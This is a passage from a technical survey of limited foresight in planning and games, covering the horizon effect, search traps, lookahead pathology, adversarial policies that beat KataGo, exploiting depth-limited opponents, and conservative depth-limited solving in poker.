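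Jiang and colleagues bound the loss from planning with a discount factor γ below the true one, γₑ. The first part of the bound is the cost of ignoring later rewards. If the largest reward per step is 1, it equals

(γₑ − γ) / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)).

This falls to zero as γ approaches γₑ. The second part, which comes from errors in the estimated model, grows with γ and shrinks as the agent gathers data. The best γ is therefore usually an intermediate value, but the bound is too loose to find it. With γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the first part alone is 90, out of a possible total reward of 100. Jiang and colleagues suggest testing different values of γ on data held back from the planner. In their experiments, this did nearly as well as the best fixed γ at each sample size.

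Another test of the idea used 1,000 randomly generated problems with a true discount factor of 0.99. The agents planned from 5 to 50 recorded runs of ten steps each. The planning discount factor that gave the smallest loss averaged between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. In a separate experiment, a planner had an exact model but could sample only some of the possible futures. A moderate planning depth worked best, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

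However, the random problems had no large cost deliberately placed just beyond the horizon. In the supplier contract, a shorter horizon would reduce the influence of bad data but also hide the charge. Even when the model is accurate, the loss from shallow planning depends on the problem. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, identifies features of the rewards and transitions that limit this loss. A planner can also vary its horizon. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes an agent that learns how inaccurate its model is around each state and looks less far ahead where the errors are larger.

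### The horizon effect

A program with a perfect model can still make errors because its search stops at a limited depth. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, Berliner (1973) coined the term *horizon effect* for errors caused by the interaction between the rule for stopping the search and the evaluation of the positions where it stops. In the best-known form, the program makes delaying moves that push an unavoidable loss beyond its search depth.

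ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* presents Berliner's classic example, in which Black's pawns are about to capture a white bishop. Any human player can see that the bishop is lost, but early programs that searched only three half-moves ahead could be fooled. (A half-move is a move by one side.)

In a simplified version, a bishop is worth 3 and a pawn 1. Black is already attacking White's bishop, which can't escape. If White makes a quiet move, Black takes the bishop, and the search returns −3. White can instead push a pawn and threaten something valuable, so Black has to respond by taking the pawn. White then moves again, and the search stops just before Black takes the bishop, returning −1. The program therefore gives up the pawn. Black can still take the bishop on the next move, which brings White's total loss to 4. If White has more pawns to offer, the program may give those up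 too.

This resembles the borrower who defers a repayment, except that the program gives the later capture no weight. The k = 1 agent in the supplier contract incurs a loss because it doesn't search far enough ahead to detect it, whereas this program detects the loss and gives something up to delay it beyond its search depth.

The usual remedy is *quiescence search*, which doesn't evaluate a position while important captures are still available. Past the normal search's depth limit, the program searches only captures. At each point, the side to move can capture or stop and accept the leaf evaluation, whichever is better for it. In the example, the search now finds that Black takes the bishop after taking the pawn. It rates the pawn push at −4 and the quiet move at −3, so the program keeps its pawn.

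Quiescence search misses losses that begin with a quiet move. If Black first has to advance a pawn to trap the bishop, a search limited to captures won't find the threat. Adding more kinds of moves would catch more of these cases, but the extra search would take much more computation. In 1992, the computer chess researcher Tony Marsland still described the horizon effect as an unresolved defect, in a passage quoted on Chess Programming Wiki.

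### Traps that sampling misses

Some programs search selectively, spending most of their time on promising moves. The best-known method of this kind is *UCT* (Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees), a form of Monte Carlo tree search. It repeatedly follows a path down the tree, evaluates a new position at the end, and uses the result to update the average value of every position along the path. At each step down, it chooses the move with the highest

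average value + c√(ln n / m),

where n is the number of visits to the current position, m is the number of visits to the position after the move, and c controls how much the program explores. The second term favours moves that the program has rarely tried. With unlimited time, UCT finds the same best move as minimax.

With limited time, averaging can hide a forced loss. Suppose a player makes a bad move, and the opponent can then win with a sequence of three exact moves. If the opponent has 30 options each time and picks at random, it finds the whole sequence on average once in 27,000 tries. UCT learns to favour better moves, but only after sampling gives it some evidence that they are better. Sampling protected the k = 1 agent from the supplier contract because every continuation was bad. It can miss a forced loss because almost every continuation is harmless, even though a competent opponent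 will choose the fatal one.

Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, measured how common such traps are in chess. In a level-5 trap, for example, the opponent can force a win within five half-moves, so the player about to make the bad move could detect it with a minimax search six half-moves deep. They took positions from 200 grandmaster games and from 200 games in which a program played some moves at random. After 47 half-moves, the player could move into a trap of level 5 or less in about 12% of the grandmaster positions and up to 15% of the others.

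They then let UCT examine as many positions as minimax needed to find the trap. The table shows UCT's ratings for one board at each level, where 1 is a certain win and −1 a certain loss. The correct rating for every trap move is −1.

| Level of trap | UCT's favourite move | Trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

UCT ranked the trap move below its top choice each time, but on the level-5 and level-7 boards the difference was tiny. The results didn't improve much when Ramanujan and colleagues started UCT inside the trap and let it examine ten times as many positions as minimax needed. It recognized the level-3 trap, but its rating of the deeper ones stayed above −0.15, apart from some runs at level 7. In the level-7 trap, UCT searched more than deep enough on average, spending nearly 95% of its time on positions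 more than seven half-moves deep, but it searched the wrong positions.

Go has few such traps because the score depends on territory across the whole board, so games rarely end abruptly. This helps explain why UCT succeeded in Go while minimax still dominated chess. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) reports that UCT played chess worse than a shallow minimax search, even with a high-quality leaf evaluation. It also finds that grandmaster games are full of "soft traps", which cost the player an advantage without immediately losing the game.

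These results apply to the UCT programs of the time. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess using a related search. A neural network guides which moves the search examines, so it doesn't have to find the winning replies by chance.

### When deeper search gives worse decisions

In the examples so far, deeper minimax search would eventually fix the problem. But around 1980, Dana Nau and Donald Beal found artificial games in which minimax makes worse decisions as it searches deeper. *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) explains that this happens because minimax can amplify errors in the leaf evaluations as it passes them back up the tree.

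Suppose each position has ten moves, and a player in a winning position has exactly one move that keeps the win. The leaf evaluation rates each position as won or lost and is wrong 10% of the time, independently for each position. The program picks at random among the moves it rates as winning, or among all ten if it rates none as winning.

| Lookahead depth | Chance of finding the winning move |
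|---|---|
| 1 | 59% |
| 2 | 34% |
| 3 | 15% |

At depth 1, the program needs only one correct rating to recognize the winning move. At depth 2, it has to confirm that the move wins against all ten replies. It rates all ten positions correctly with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so it usually rejects the right move. By depth 3, it does little better than choosing at random, which would succeed 10% of the time.

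Nau, Luštrek and colleagues studied what causes this *lookahead pathology* in *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010). According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022), Nau and colleagues found that the pathology is worst when there are many moves per position, when neighbouring positions have unrelated values, and when the leaf evaluation can take only a few values. The example meets all three conditions. In chess, neighbouring positions usually have related values, since a player who is a queen ahead will still be ahead after most moves. Nau and colleagues found that the pathology was not widespread in real games, although it could occur in some parts of chess and in variants of the board game kalah.

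Nguyen and Ramanujan tested whether UCT has the same problem. They generated artificial games with a *critical rate*, the chance that a move other than the best one turns a win into a loss. They ran UCT on 500 games per setting, with searches of 10 to 100,000 positions. When the critical rate was 1, more search led to worse decisions regardless of the other settings. When it was 0.5, the effect almost disappeared.

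They also proved that UCT can get worse with more search even when every leaf evaluation is correct. If it explores so much that it searches all moves evenly, the averages for good and bad moves become almost the same, because deep positions contain about the same share of wins after either kind of move. The proof requires an extreme value of c, about 330 for a search of 100 positions, whereas Ramanujan and colleagues had used 0.4 in their chess experiments. In the artificial games, however, the pathology appeared at much lower values.

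It's less clear how much this matters in real games. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated that 40 to 50% of the chess positions they sampled had a critical rate above 0.9. That estimate is probably too high, because they counted a position as won for whichever side the chess program Stockfish preferred, however slightly. A move from a tiny advantage to a tiny disadvantage therefore counted as turning a win into a loss.

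In pathfinding, where a single agent looks for a short route, *Thinking Too Much* calls the pathology a practical problem. The remedy is also uncertain there, since one study found that distance estimates that never exceed the true distance prevent it, while another found that pessimistic estimates do. Before giving a program more time to search, a developer can measure how its performance changes with the amount of search, as Nguyen and Ramanujan advise.

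### How weak opponents beat a superhuman Go program

Go provides striking evidence that a strong search program can have large blind spots. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs, called adversaries, to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. Each adversary played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's moves, but could not see the network's weights.

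The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule to stop KataGo from passing prematurely, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

The researchers trained a second adversary against the protected program. This adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo measures search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. The table shows how often the adversary won.

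| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 visits | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

KataGo had the rule against early passing in the first two rows but not in the last two. The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the drop from 82% to 72% could be due to chance, but the overall decline is clear. At 4,096 visits, KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

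The adversary loses to human amateurs and beats KataGo only by exploiting a particular weakness. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games, then won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

More search helped only partly, because KataGo's network badly misjudges these rings. For most of the game, KataGo typically gave itself more than a 99% chance of winning, and it often recognized the danger only one move before the capture. The network is likely to make the same mistake in position after position, so averaging over many of them doesn't correct it, whereas the errors in the toy example of lookahead pathology were independent. The search also uses the network to decide which moves to examine, so it may neglect the moves that would reveal the danger. It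 can discover the danger by reaching the capture, but by then the ring is often beyond saving. Each stone KataGo adds to the ring also gives it more to lose, as in a commitment trap.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions where the attack was under way. Networks trained this way soon beat the original adversary almost every time. After more training, however, the adversary used a slightly different version of the attack to win 47% of its games against a May 2023 network at 4,096 visits.

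In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they spent nine rounds alternately training KataGo against an adversary and the adversary against the improved KataGo. In the other, they replaced the usual type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, to see whether the old design had caused the weakness. Newly trained adversaries beat every defence.

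| Defence | Type of attack | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same network | Offering KataGo a bad exchange of stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same network | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
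| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the fifth row won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. But each defended network remained vulnerable to some version of the ring attack, including versions that human players find easy to handle. Training on known attacks mostly taught KataGo to stop those particular attacks and did not generalize well to slightly different rings. These results cover networks up to May 2024 and don't show how vulnerable later versions are.

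Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power, so they suggest training against a much larger variety. But finding attacks takes far more computing power than defending against them. In their nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the defences. They also suggest updating the program while an adversary is still learning to beat it, so that the adversary has no fixed target. But if the program keeps learning, a patient opponent could exploit it, as such opponents exploit other learning algorithms.

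## What limited foresight does to the outcome of a game

The adversaries that beat KataGo had to discover its weakness by playing against it. A player who already knew how far its opponent looked ahead, and how the opponent judged the positions where its search stopped, could plan the best way to exploit it. But when all the players have short foresight, they can all end up better off than players who see the whole game.

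### Playing against an opponent of known depth

Kroer and Sandholm model a game between a rational player, who can analyse the whole game tree, and a limited player with lookahead depth k. The model covers games such as poker, in which some information is hidden from players. An *information set* is a group of positions that a player can't tell apart. For example, a player who holds a jack may not know whether the opponent holds a queen or a king.

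The rational player commits to a strategy, and the limited player responds to it. In an information set, the limited player values an action a at

Σₛ P(s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′).

Here s runs over the positions the limited player might be in, and P(s) is the probability of each, given the rational player's strategy. The positions s′ lie k levels further down, and h(s′) is the leaf evaluation. The chance of reaching s′ depends on luck, the rational player's actual strategy, and the limited player's best plan within the window. The limited player is therefore right about everything inside its window, so its mistakes all come from h.

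Kuhn poker shows how much a player can lose through these mistakes. The deck is a king, a queen and a jack. Ann and Ben each put in 1 and get one card, and the higher card wins. Ann can check (bet nothing) or bet 1. If she checks, Ben can check, which ends the hand, or bet 1. A player facing a bet can call or fold. If both play perfectly, Ann loses an average of 1/18 per hand.

Suppose Ben has k = 1 and takes his leaf evaluations from an equilibrium in which Ann always checks first. If Ben then bets, she calls with the king, folds the jack, and calls with the queen a third of the time. When Ben holds the jack and Ann has checked, checking loses 1. Betting loses 2 against a king and breaks even on average against a queen, since (1/3)(−2) + (2/3)(1) = 0. If Ann is equally likely to hold either card, betting also loses 1 on average, so Ben is indifferent.

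Ann can exploit this with two changes. She occasionally bets with the king, which makes a queen slightly more likely when she checks, so Ben now always bets with the jack. She also always calls with the queen, which Ben doesn't account for because her reply to his bet is beyond his window. Ann now wins almost 1/6 per hand.

If Ben had k = 2, he would see that Ann calls with both cards, and he would stop bluffing. He could look ahead to the end of any hand, so he would get everything perfect play can guarantee him. Ann's strategy would then lose about 1/6 per hand, three times what she would lose with perfect play. An exploiter therefore has to be right about its opponent. Kroer and Sandholm suggest applications in which the limited player is unlikely to exploit the other player in return, such as steering the evolution of a disease or planning ticket inspections. Later work makes the exploiter's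 strategy robust to errors about h.

### Results from two poker games

Kroer and Sandholm computed the rational player's best strategy in Kuhn poker, whose game tree has 55 positions, and in KJ, which has 199. KJ uses two kings and two jacks, with a shared card revealed between two rounds of betting. The limited player evaluated the positions where its lookahead ended using their expected values in an equilibrium, with random errors of varying size added. The researchers averaged at least 1,000 runs for each setting and assumed that the limited player broke ties in the way worst for the rational player.

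In Kuhn poker, a rational player moving first could exploit a depth-1 opponent even when the opponent's evaluations contained no errors, but could not exploit an error-free depth-2 opponent. At both depths, the rational player's winnings rose steadily as the errors grew.

The 2015 and 2020 versions of the paper report different results for KJ. In 2015, Kroer and Sandholm reported that the depth-2 player did worse than the depth-1 player when each position had its own independent error, and they called this the first known lookahead pathology in a game with hidden information. In 2020, they reported that the depth-1 player did significantly worse than the depth-2 player when the errors were small, and about as well when the errors were large. They no longer claimed to have found a pathology, so the 2015 result is poor evidence for one. In both versions, they found no pathology in KJ when the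 final payoffs were exact and errors accumulated with distance from the end of the game, an error model they consider more realistic.

Exact equilibrium values can also mislead a player in positions that the equilibrium never reaches. Suppose Ann can lead Ben to a position where he either stops, with no payment, or lets Ann decide which of them pays the other 100. If the equilibrium never reaches that position, it can assign Ann any decision there, even the foolish one of paying Ben. Ben's leaf evaluation then values continuing at 100, so he continues, and Ann takes 100 from him. In the 2015 version of their paper, Kroer and Sandholm prove that such losses can be arbitrarily large and can occur at any finite lookahead depth. Ben would avoid this loss if he took his values from an equilibrium that requires sensible play in every position.

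### How hard it is to find the best exploit

The rational player can find its best strategy efficiently if the limited player always knows which position it is in, looks one move ahead, and breaks ties by a fixed rule. The rational player can then use h alone to predict the limited player's every move, so it only has to work out its best response. The problem is also manageable if ties always go against the rational player.

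If any of these conditions fails, the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case efficiently. When k = 2, for example, the limited player's move depends on what the rational player will do next, so the rational player needs one plan that steers its opponent well in many positions at once.

The problem becomes harder if the limited player breaks ties in the rational player's favour. This can only raise the rational player's winnings, but that player now has to work out which combination of tied moves and its own moves would be best. Kroer and Sandholm prove that even guaranteeing more than 7/8 of the best possible result is NP-hard.

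The algorithm for finding the best exploit solved most KJ cases in less than two seconds, but it did not finish within two hours on Leduc poker, which has 1,935 positions. This difficulty doesn't protect a limited player much, because an opponent can profit without finding the best exploit, as Ann did in Kuhn poker with only two changes to her strategy.

### The centipede game

In poker, one player's gain is the other's loss. In the *centipede game*, introduced by Robert Rosenthal in 1981, two players can both gain by continuing, but each is tempted to stop first.

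Suppose Ann and Ben each start with 1 point and take turns, with Ann going first. On each turn, a player can either stop the game, in which case both keep the points they have, or pass, in which case the player who passes loses 1 point and the other gains 3. The game ends after at most ten moves.

At move 10, Ben would get 12 by stopping and 11 by passing, so he stops. At move 9, Ann would get 9 by stopping but only 8 by passing, because Ben would then stop, so she stops. The same argument applies to every earlier move. With full backward induction, Ann stops immediately and each player gets 1.

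If both players look only k moves ahead, they value the last position they can see by averaging all the results still possible from there, counting each stopping point equally. With k = 2, Ann values the position after two passes at about 6.1 for herself and 7.9 for Ben. Stopping would give Ben 4, so she expects him to pass, and she passes too. The players keep passing until one of them can see the end of the game.

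| Lookahead depth of both players | Move at which the game stops | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each extra step of depth reduces the combined payoff by 2. But the short-sighted players do well only because their leaf evaluation averages the possible continuations, most of which are better than stopping. If they instead valued the edge of the window at what each player had there, Ann would stop at move 1 whatever her depth. In the supplier contract, the same averaging kept the agent out because all the continuations were bad.

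A player still gains by seeing slightly further than the other. If Ann and Ben both have k = 2 and Ben moves to k = 3, he stops at move 8 and gets 10 instead of 9, while Ann's payoff falls from 9 to 6. If Ann then moves to k = 4, she stops at move 7 and gets 7, while Ben's payoff falls from 10 to 7. Each increase in k raises that player's payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 3. If they keep increasing k in turn, they end up with 1 each.

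### Uncertainty about the other player's foresight

Even a player who sees the whole centipede game may have good reason to pass. Suppose Ben is such a player and Ann has passed at move 1. If he stops, he gets 4. If he passes and Ann has k = 2, he can keep passing until move 8 and then take 10. If she is far-sighted and stops at move 3, he gets 3. Passing has the higher expected payoff if there is more than a 1/7 chance that Ann has k = 2.

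*Limited Foresight Equilibrium* (Rampal, 2022) develops a general model of games in which each player sees some number of future stages and doesn't know how many the others see. Players revise their beliefs about each other during the game, and far-sighted players take into account what their own moves reveal. Rampal shows that the model can account for experimental results on bargaining and the centipede game.

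The centipede game is a poor test of the theory because a player may pass simply because they believe the other player is kind. In one study, people changed their strategy when they faced a student instead of a chess expert. They might have expected the student to reason less well or to be more cooperative.

In *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices*, Rampal (2020) tested people on a game that rules out cooperation. Two players take turns removing one, two or three items from a set of nine, and whoever takes the last item loses. The second player can always win by taking four minus the number the first player just took. Rampal paid 500 units for winning as the first player, 200 for winning as the second, and 50 for losing, to make exploiting a weak opponent worthwhile. Both players chose a position, and the computer followed one of the two choices at random.

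A player who knows the winning method can earn a guaranteed 200 by going second. Going first earns 500 if the opponent makes a mistake, which happens with probability p, and 50 otherwise. Going first therefore earns more on average if 500p + 50(1 − p) > 200, or p > 1/3.

In the first experiment, 74 of the 154 participants practised for 12 rounds among themselves. They then played eight rounds in a pool that included the 80 newcomers, and Rampal told everyone whether their opponent had practised. By the end of the practice rounds, almost all the trained players had learned the winning method. They were significantly more likely to go first against a newcomer than against another trained player, at least in the first four mixed rounds. In a second experiment, trained players saw only how their opponent had done in a similar game against a computer, and they went first more often against those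 who had lost.

Mistakes also became less common as fewer items remained, as we would expect if people can reason only a few moves ahead. Rampal's model fitted the choices better than two alternatives. One assumes that players differ in how many rounds of "I think that you think" reasoning they do, and the other that they make random errors, which are less likely when more is at stake. In *Limited backward induction*, Mantovani likewise found that most people playing a modified counting game reasoned strategically only about nearby moves.

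### Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Short foresight can also help players cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 5 points per round and mutual defection gives each 1, while a player who defects on a cooperator gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. If both know that there are ten rounds and reason backward from the last one, they defect every time and score 10 points each.

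Now suppose the players learn only after the ninth round that the tenth is the last. Until then, they follow a rule called *Pavlov*, under which each defects if their moves differed in the previous round and cooperates otherwise. A player who defects early gains 1 in that round, but retaliation leaves them with 1 instead of 5 in the next, so neither has a reason to defect while they expect another round. They cooperate for nine rounds, defect in the tenth, and earn 46 each.

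*Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation* (Jehiel, 2001) studies games that go on forever. In a *limited forecast equilibrium*, each player correctly predicts everyone's moves for a fixed number of upcoming rounds, but its view of later rounds varies randomly with its state of mind. According to *Three Steps Ahead* (Heller, 2014), Jehiel showed that in the prisoner's dilemma, players cooperate in every equilibrium after the first few rounds. This is a strong result because with unlimited foresight, defecting forever is always an equilibrium too. In his own summary, Jehiel claims only that limited foresight may "sometimes" have this effect.

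Jehiel takes the players' foresight as given. Heller shows that short-sighted players can survive if others sometimes recognize them as short-sighted, even when one more step of foresight gives a player the advantage of defecting one round earlier than its opponent.

In Heller's model, a player with foresight k learns when the game will end once k rounds remain. Each player has a probability p of observing the other's foresight. More successful types become more common over time. Under certain conditions, the population settles into a mixture of players who look one step ahead and players who look three.

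The two types behave the same until the last three rounds. One-step players then follow Pavlov until the last round, when they defect. In the third-to-last round, three-step players defect if they know the other player also looks three steps ahead, and otherwise follow Pavlov. They then defect in the last two rounds. With the payoffs above and p = 0.5, the average totals for the last three rounds are as follows.

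| Type of player | Against a one-step player | Against a three-step player |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | 11 | 6 |
| Three-step | 12 | 5 |

The three-step player beats the one-step player by defecting in the second-to-last round. But a one-step player earns more against a three-step player than another three-step player would, because its opponent knows it won't defect until the last round and so cooperates for one more round. When each type makes up half the population, both average 8.5. This mixture is stable because whichever type becomes more common earns less than the other. Everyone would earn 11 if all players looked one step ahead, but 5 if they all looked three steps ahead.

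Suppose mutual cooperation pays A instead of 5, and defecting on a cooperator pays A + 1. If foresight has no cost of its own, the share of one-step players is then

1 − 1/(p(A − 1)).

If p is too low, being recognizably short-sighted is no longer an advantage. If p is too high, players compete to defect ever earlier, and the mixture of one-step and three-step players breaks down. Heller also finds other stable populations, including some that alternate between cooperation and defection in fixed cycles, but if A > 3, the mixture is the only stable outcome in which players cooperate early on.

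Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker found a similar pattern of late defection in a 1986 experiment with ten-round games. People usually cooperated in the first six rounds and began to defect only in the last four. This is consistent with limited foresight, but it doesn't show that people evolved or learned it in the way Heller describes.

### Markets and shared resources

In the centipede game and the prisoner's dilemma, more foresight for everyone lowers the players' combined payoff. Mirrokni and colleagues compare stable outcomes in several kinds of game when all the players look one move ahead or further, and show that more foresight doesn't always lower the combined payoff.

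One example is a market in which two firms take turns choosing how much to produce, production is free, and the price is 1 minus the total output. If its rival produces q, a firm that looks one turn ahead maximizes its immediate profit by producing (1 − q)/2. A firm that looks two turns ahead expects that raising its own output will make its rival cut back, so it maximizes its profit over the two turns by producing 1/2 − q/3.

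The table shows where their output settles. Total surplus is the benefit to the firms and their customers combined.

| Turns each firm looks ahead | Output | Profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.333 and 0.333 | 0.111 and 0.111 | 0.444 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.400 and 0.300 | 0.120 and 0.090 | 0.455 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.375 and 0.375 | 0.094 and 0.094 | 0.469 |

Each firm earns more by looking two turns ahead, whatever its rival does. But if both do so, both earn less than two myopic firms would. They produce 12.5% more, which lowers the price, and their customers gain more than the firms lose, so total surplus rises by 5.5%. With still more foresight, the gain in total surplus shrinks slightly, to 4.9% in the limit.

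Each two-turn firm also wrongly expects the other to look only one turn ahead and cut its output to 0.3125, when the other actually keeps producing 0.375. If only one firm looks two turns ahead, and it cares only about its profit after the rival's reply, it predicts that reply correctly. It produces 0.5 and the rival 0.25, the same outcome as if it had committed to its output in advance. Its profit of 0.125 is its Stackelberg value, apart from any gain from randomizing.

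Foresight can also help people who share costs. Suppose ten users share a connection that costs 10, so each pays 1. Another connection would cost only 1, but the first user to switch would pay all of it and save nothing. A user who looks two moves ahead expects the next user to follow, because they would then pay only 0.50 each. This makes switching worthwhile even without an agreement.

In other games, the same kind of prediction can be disastrous. Mirrokni and colleagues construct a game in which Ann and Ben each choose B, T or G, and each player's payoff is what their choice adds to a common total. In one version, the total is 12 if both choose B and 100 if both choose G. If both start at B and take turns looking one move ahead, Ann switches to T, Ben switches to G, Ann switches to G, and both stay there.

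If Ann looks two moves ahead, she considers Ben's best reply to each of her choices. She expects a payoff of 6 from B, since Ben would reply with T. She expects 4 from T and 5 from G, since Ben would reply to either with G. She therefore chooses B. Ben reasons the same way and also chooses B, so neither makes the reply the other was relying on, and they produce a total of 12. We could make the best total as large as we like without changing their choices.

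The table summarizes what Mirrokni and colleagues proved about several games. A "bounded" loss means the result is always within some fixed factor of the best possible one, however large the game.

| Game | Looking one move ahead | Looking further ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Auction for advertising slots | Unbounded loss | No loss or bounded loss at k = 2, depending on how cautious the bidders are |
| Two competing firms | 0.444 total surplus | 0.469 at k = 2 |
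| Choosing routes in traffic | Bounded loss | Bounded loss at k = 2 |
| Adding to a common total | Bounded loss | Unbounded loss possible at k = 2 |
| Sharing a connection among n users | Up to n times the lowest cost | Up to n/k times the lowest cost |

Except for those about firms, these results cover worst cases, so they don't show how much foresight would matter in a typical auction or road network. But they are enough to establish that the players' lookahead depth alone doesn't predict whether the group will do well.

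### What players need to know about each other

Extra foresight usually helps a player if the other players don't change their depth and the player predicts their moves correctly. In the centipede game, suppose Ben sees all ten moves and Ann's depth is k = 2. If Ben knows her depth, he gets 10. If he assumes she sees as far as he does, he stops at move 2 and gets 4, which is less than the 9 he would get if his own depth were k = 2.

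The models differ greatly in what players know about each other. Kroer and Sandholm's rational player knows its opponent's depth and leaf evaluation exactly, and the limited player knows the rational player's strategy. Jehiel's players don't need to know each other's depth, but their forecasts must be correct within their own horizon. Heller's players observe their opponent's foresight only sometimes, and Rampal's must infer it from the opponent's moves. Mirrokni and colleagues' players don't learn about each other. Each player assumes that the next player to move looks one move less far ahead than it does, even after seeing that this is wrong.

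In Turrini's framework, a player can't believe that another player sees a part of the game that it can't see. This restriction is natural for an agent that predicts others by searching its own game tree. Such an agent can't predict the moves of an opponent who sees further than it does.

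## Conservative planning when the future beyond the horizon is unknown

In *conservative planning*, an agent that can't predict a more far-sighted opponent chooses moves whose results will be acceptable even if the unseen part of the game turns out badly. The main methods guard against different unknowns: the opponent's later moves, the opponent's aims, the odds of a large loss, and how much the agent would lose by leaving. All of them need some information in advance and give up some profit, and an opponent who knows which method the agent uses can sometimes exploit it.

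### Letting the opponent choose what happens after the horizon

A chess program gives each leaf of its search tree a single value. In games with hidden information, a single value can be useless even when it is correct. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) shows this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner takes 1 point from the loser, or 2 if either of them played Scissors. Ann chooses first, hiding her choice, and then Ben chooses. Ann's best strategy is to play Rock and Paper 40% of the time each and Scissors 20%, which earns her 0 on average whatever Ben does.

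Suppose Ann's search stops after her own move and uses leaf values that assume perfect play from there. Under that assumption Ben also plays 40/40/20, and each of Ann's moves is worth 0 against that mixture. The search therefore gives the same value to all her strategies, including always playing Rock, which loses 1 per game once Ben switches to Paper.

Brown and colleagues solve this by letting the opponent choose among several *continuations* where the search stops. Each continuation is a complete plan for the rest of the game. Ben has three in this game, and the table shows Ann's payoffs.

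| Ann's move | Ben continues with Rock | Ben continues with Paper | Ben continues with Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | 2 | 0 |

Ann looks for the mixture of moves with the best result in its worst column. The 40/40/20 mixture earns 0 in every column, and any other mixture loses in at least one, so the search now finds the right strategy.

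Ben must choose the same continuation in all positions that look alike to him. If he could choose separately for each of Ann's moves, she would expect the worst number in every row. She would then play Rock every time and expect to lose 1, although she can actually guarantee 0.

The method needs the value of each continuation at each leaf, assuming the agent itself plays well after the horizon. A search that begins mid-game also needs the value the opponent could have secured by then. Brown and colleagues prove that if the list of continuations includes every deterministic one, these inputs are enough to compute a strategy that is part of an equilibrium of the whole game.

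A shorter list of Ben's possible moves can be dangerous. If Ann leaves out Scissors, her best mixture is 80% Paper and 20% Scissors, and she expects to win 0.4 per game. But if Ben does play Scissors, she loses 1.6 per game on average.

Poker has too many continuations to list, so Brown and colleagues computed a rough strategy for the whole game and then altered the opponent's part of it. One version multiplied the opponent's probability of folding by ten and then rescaled the probabilities, and others made the opponent call or raise more often. For the first betting round, they built a list of ten continuations by repeatedly adding an approximate best reply to the program's latest strategy.

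Their program, Modicum, played two earlier champions at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. The table shows its average winnings per hand, in thousandths of the big blind (a forced opening bet), with 95% confidence intervals.

| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Rough strategy without search | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one value per leaf | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
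| Search with several continuations | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

The extra continuations turned a loss to Baby Tartanian8 into a small win. The improvement against Slumbot is less certain, because the intervals overlap. Modicum needed 700 processor-core hours to prepare, compared with about two million for Baby Tartanian8. It estimated the value of its second-round continuations by simulation. A version that used a small neural network instead lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 11 ± 10.

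*Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) uses a version of this method in which both players choose a strategy for the rest of the game at the depth limit. The agent normally has to know the rules, but *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) instead searches a model that the agent has learned. That model doesn't explicitly represent chance events such as the deal of a card.

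The method can also make a program too cautious. If the rough strategy has flaws, some continuations will do better against it than any could against perfect play, and the program will guard against losses it could have avoided. Brown and colleagues suggest lowering the value of such continuations to the opponent. An overly cautious program may fold too often, and an opponent could profit by bluffing. If Ben bets 2 with a worthless hand to win a pot of 2, he breaks even when Ann folds half the time. If she folds 70% of the time, he earns 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8 per bluff on average.

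### When the opponent's aims are uncertain

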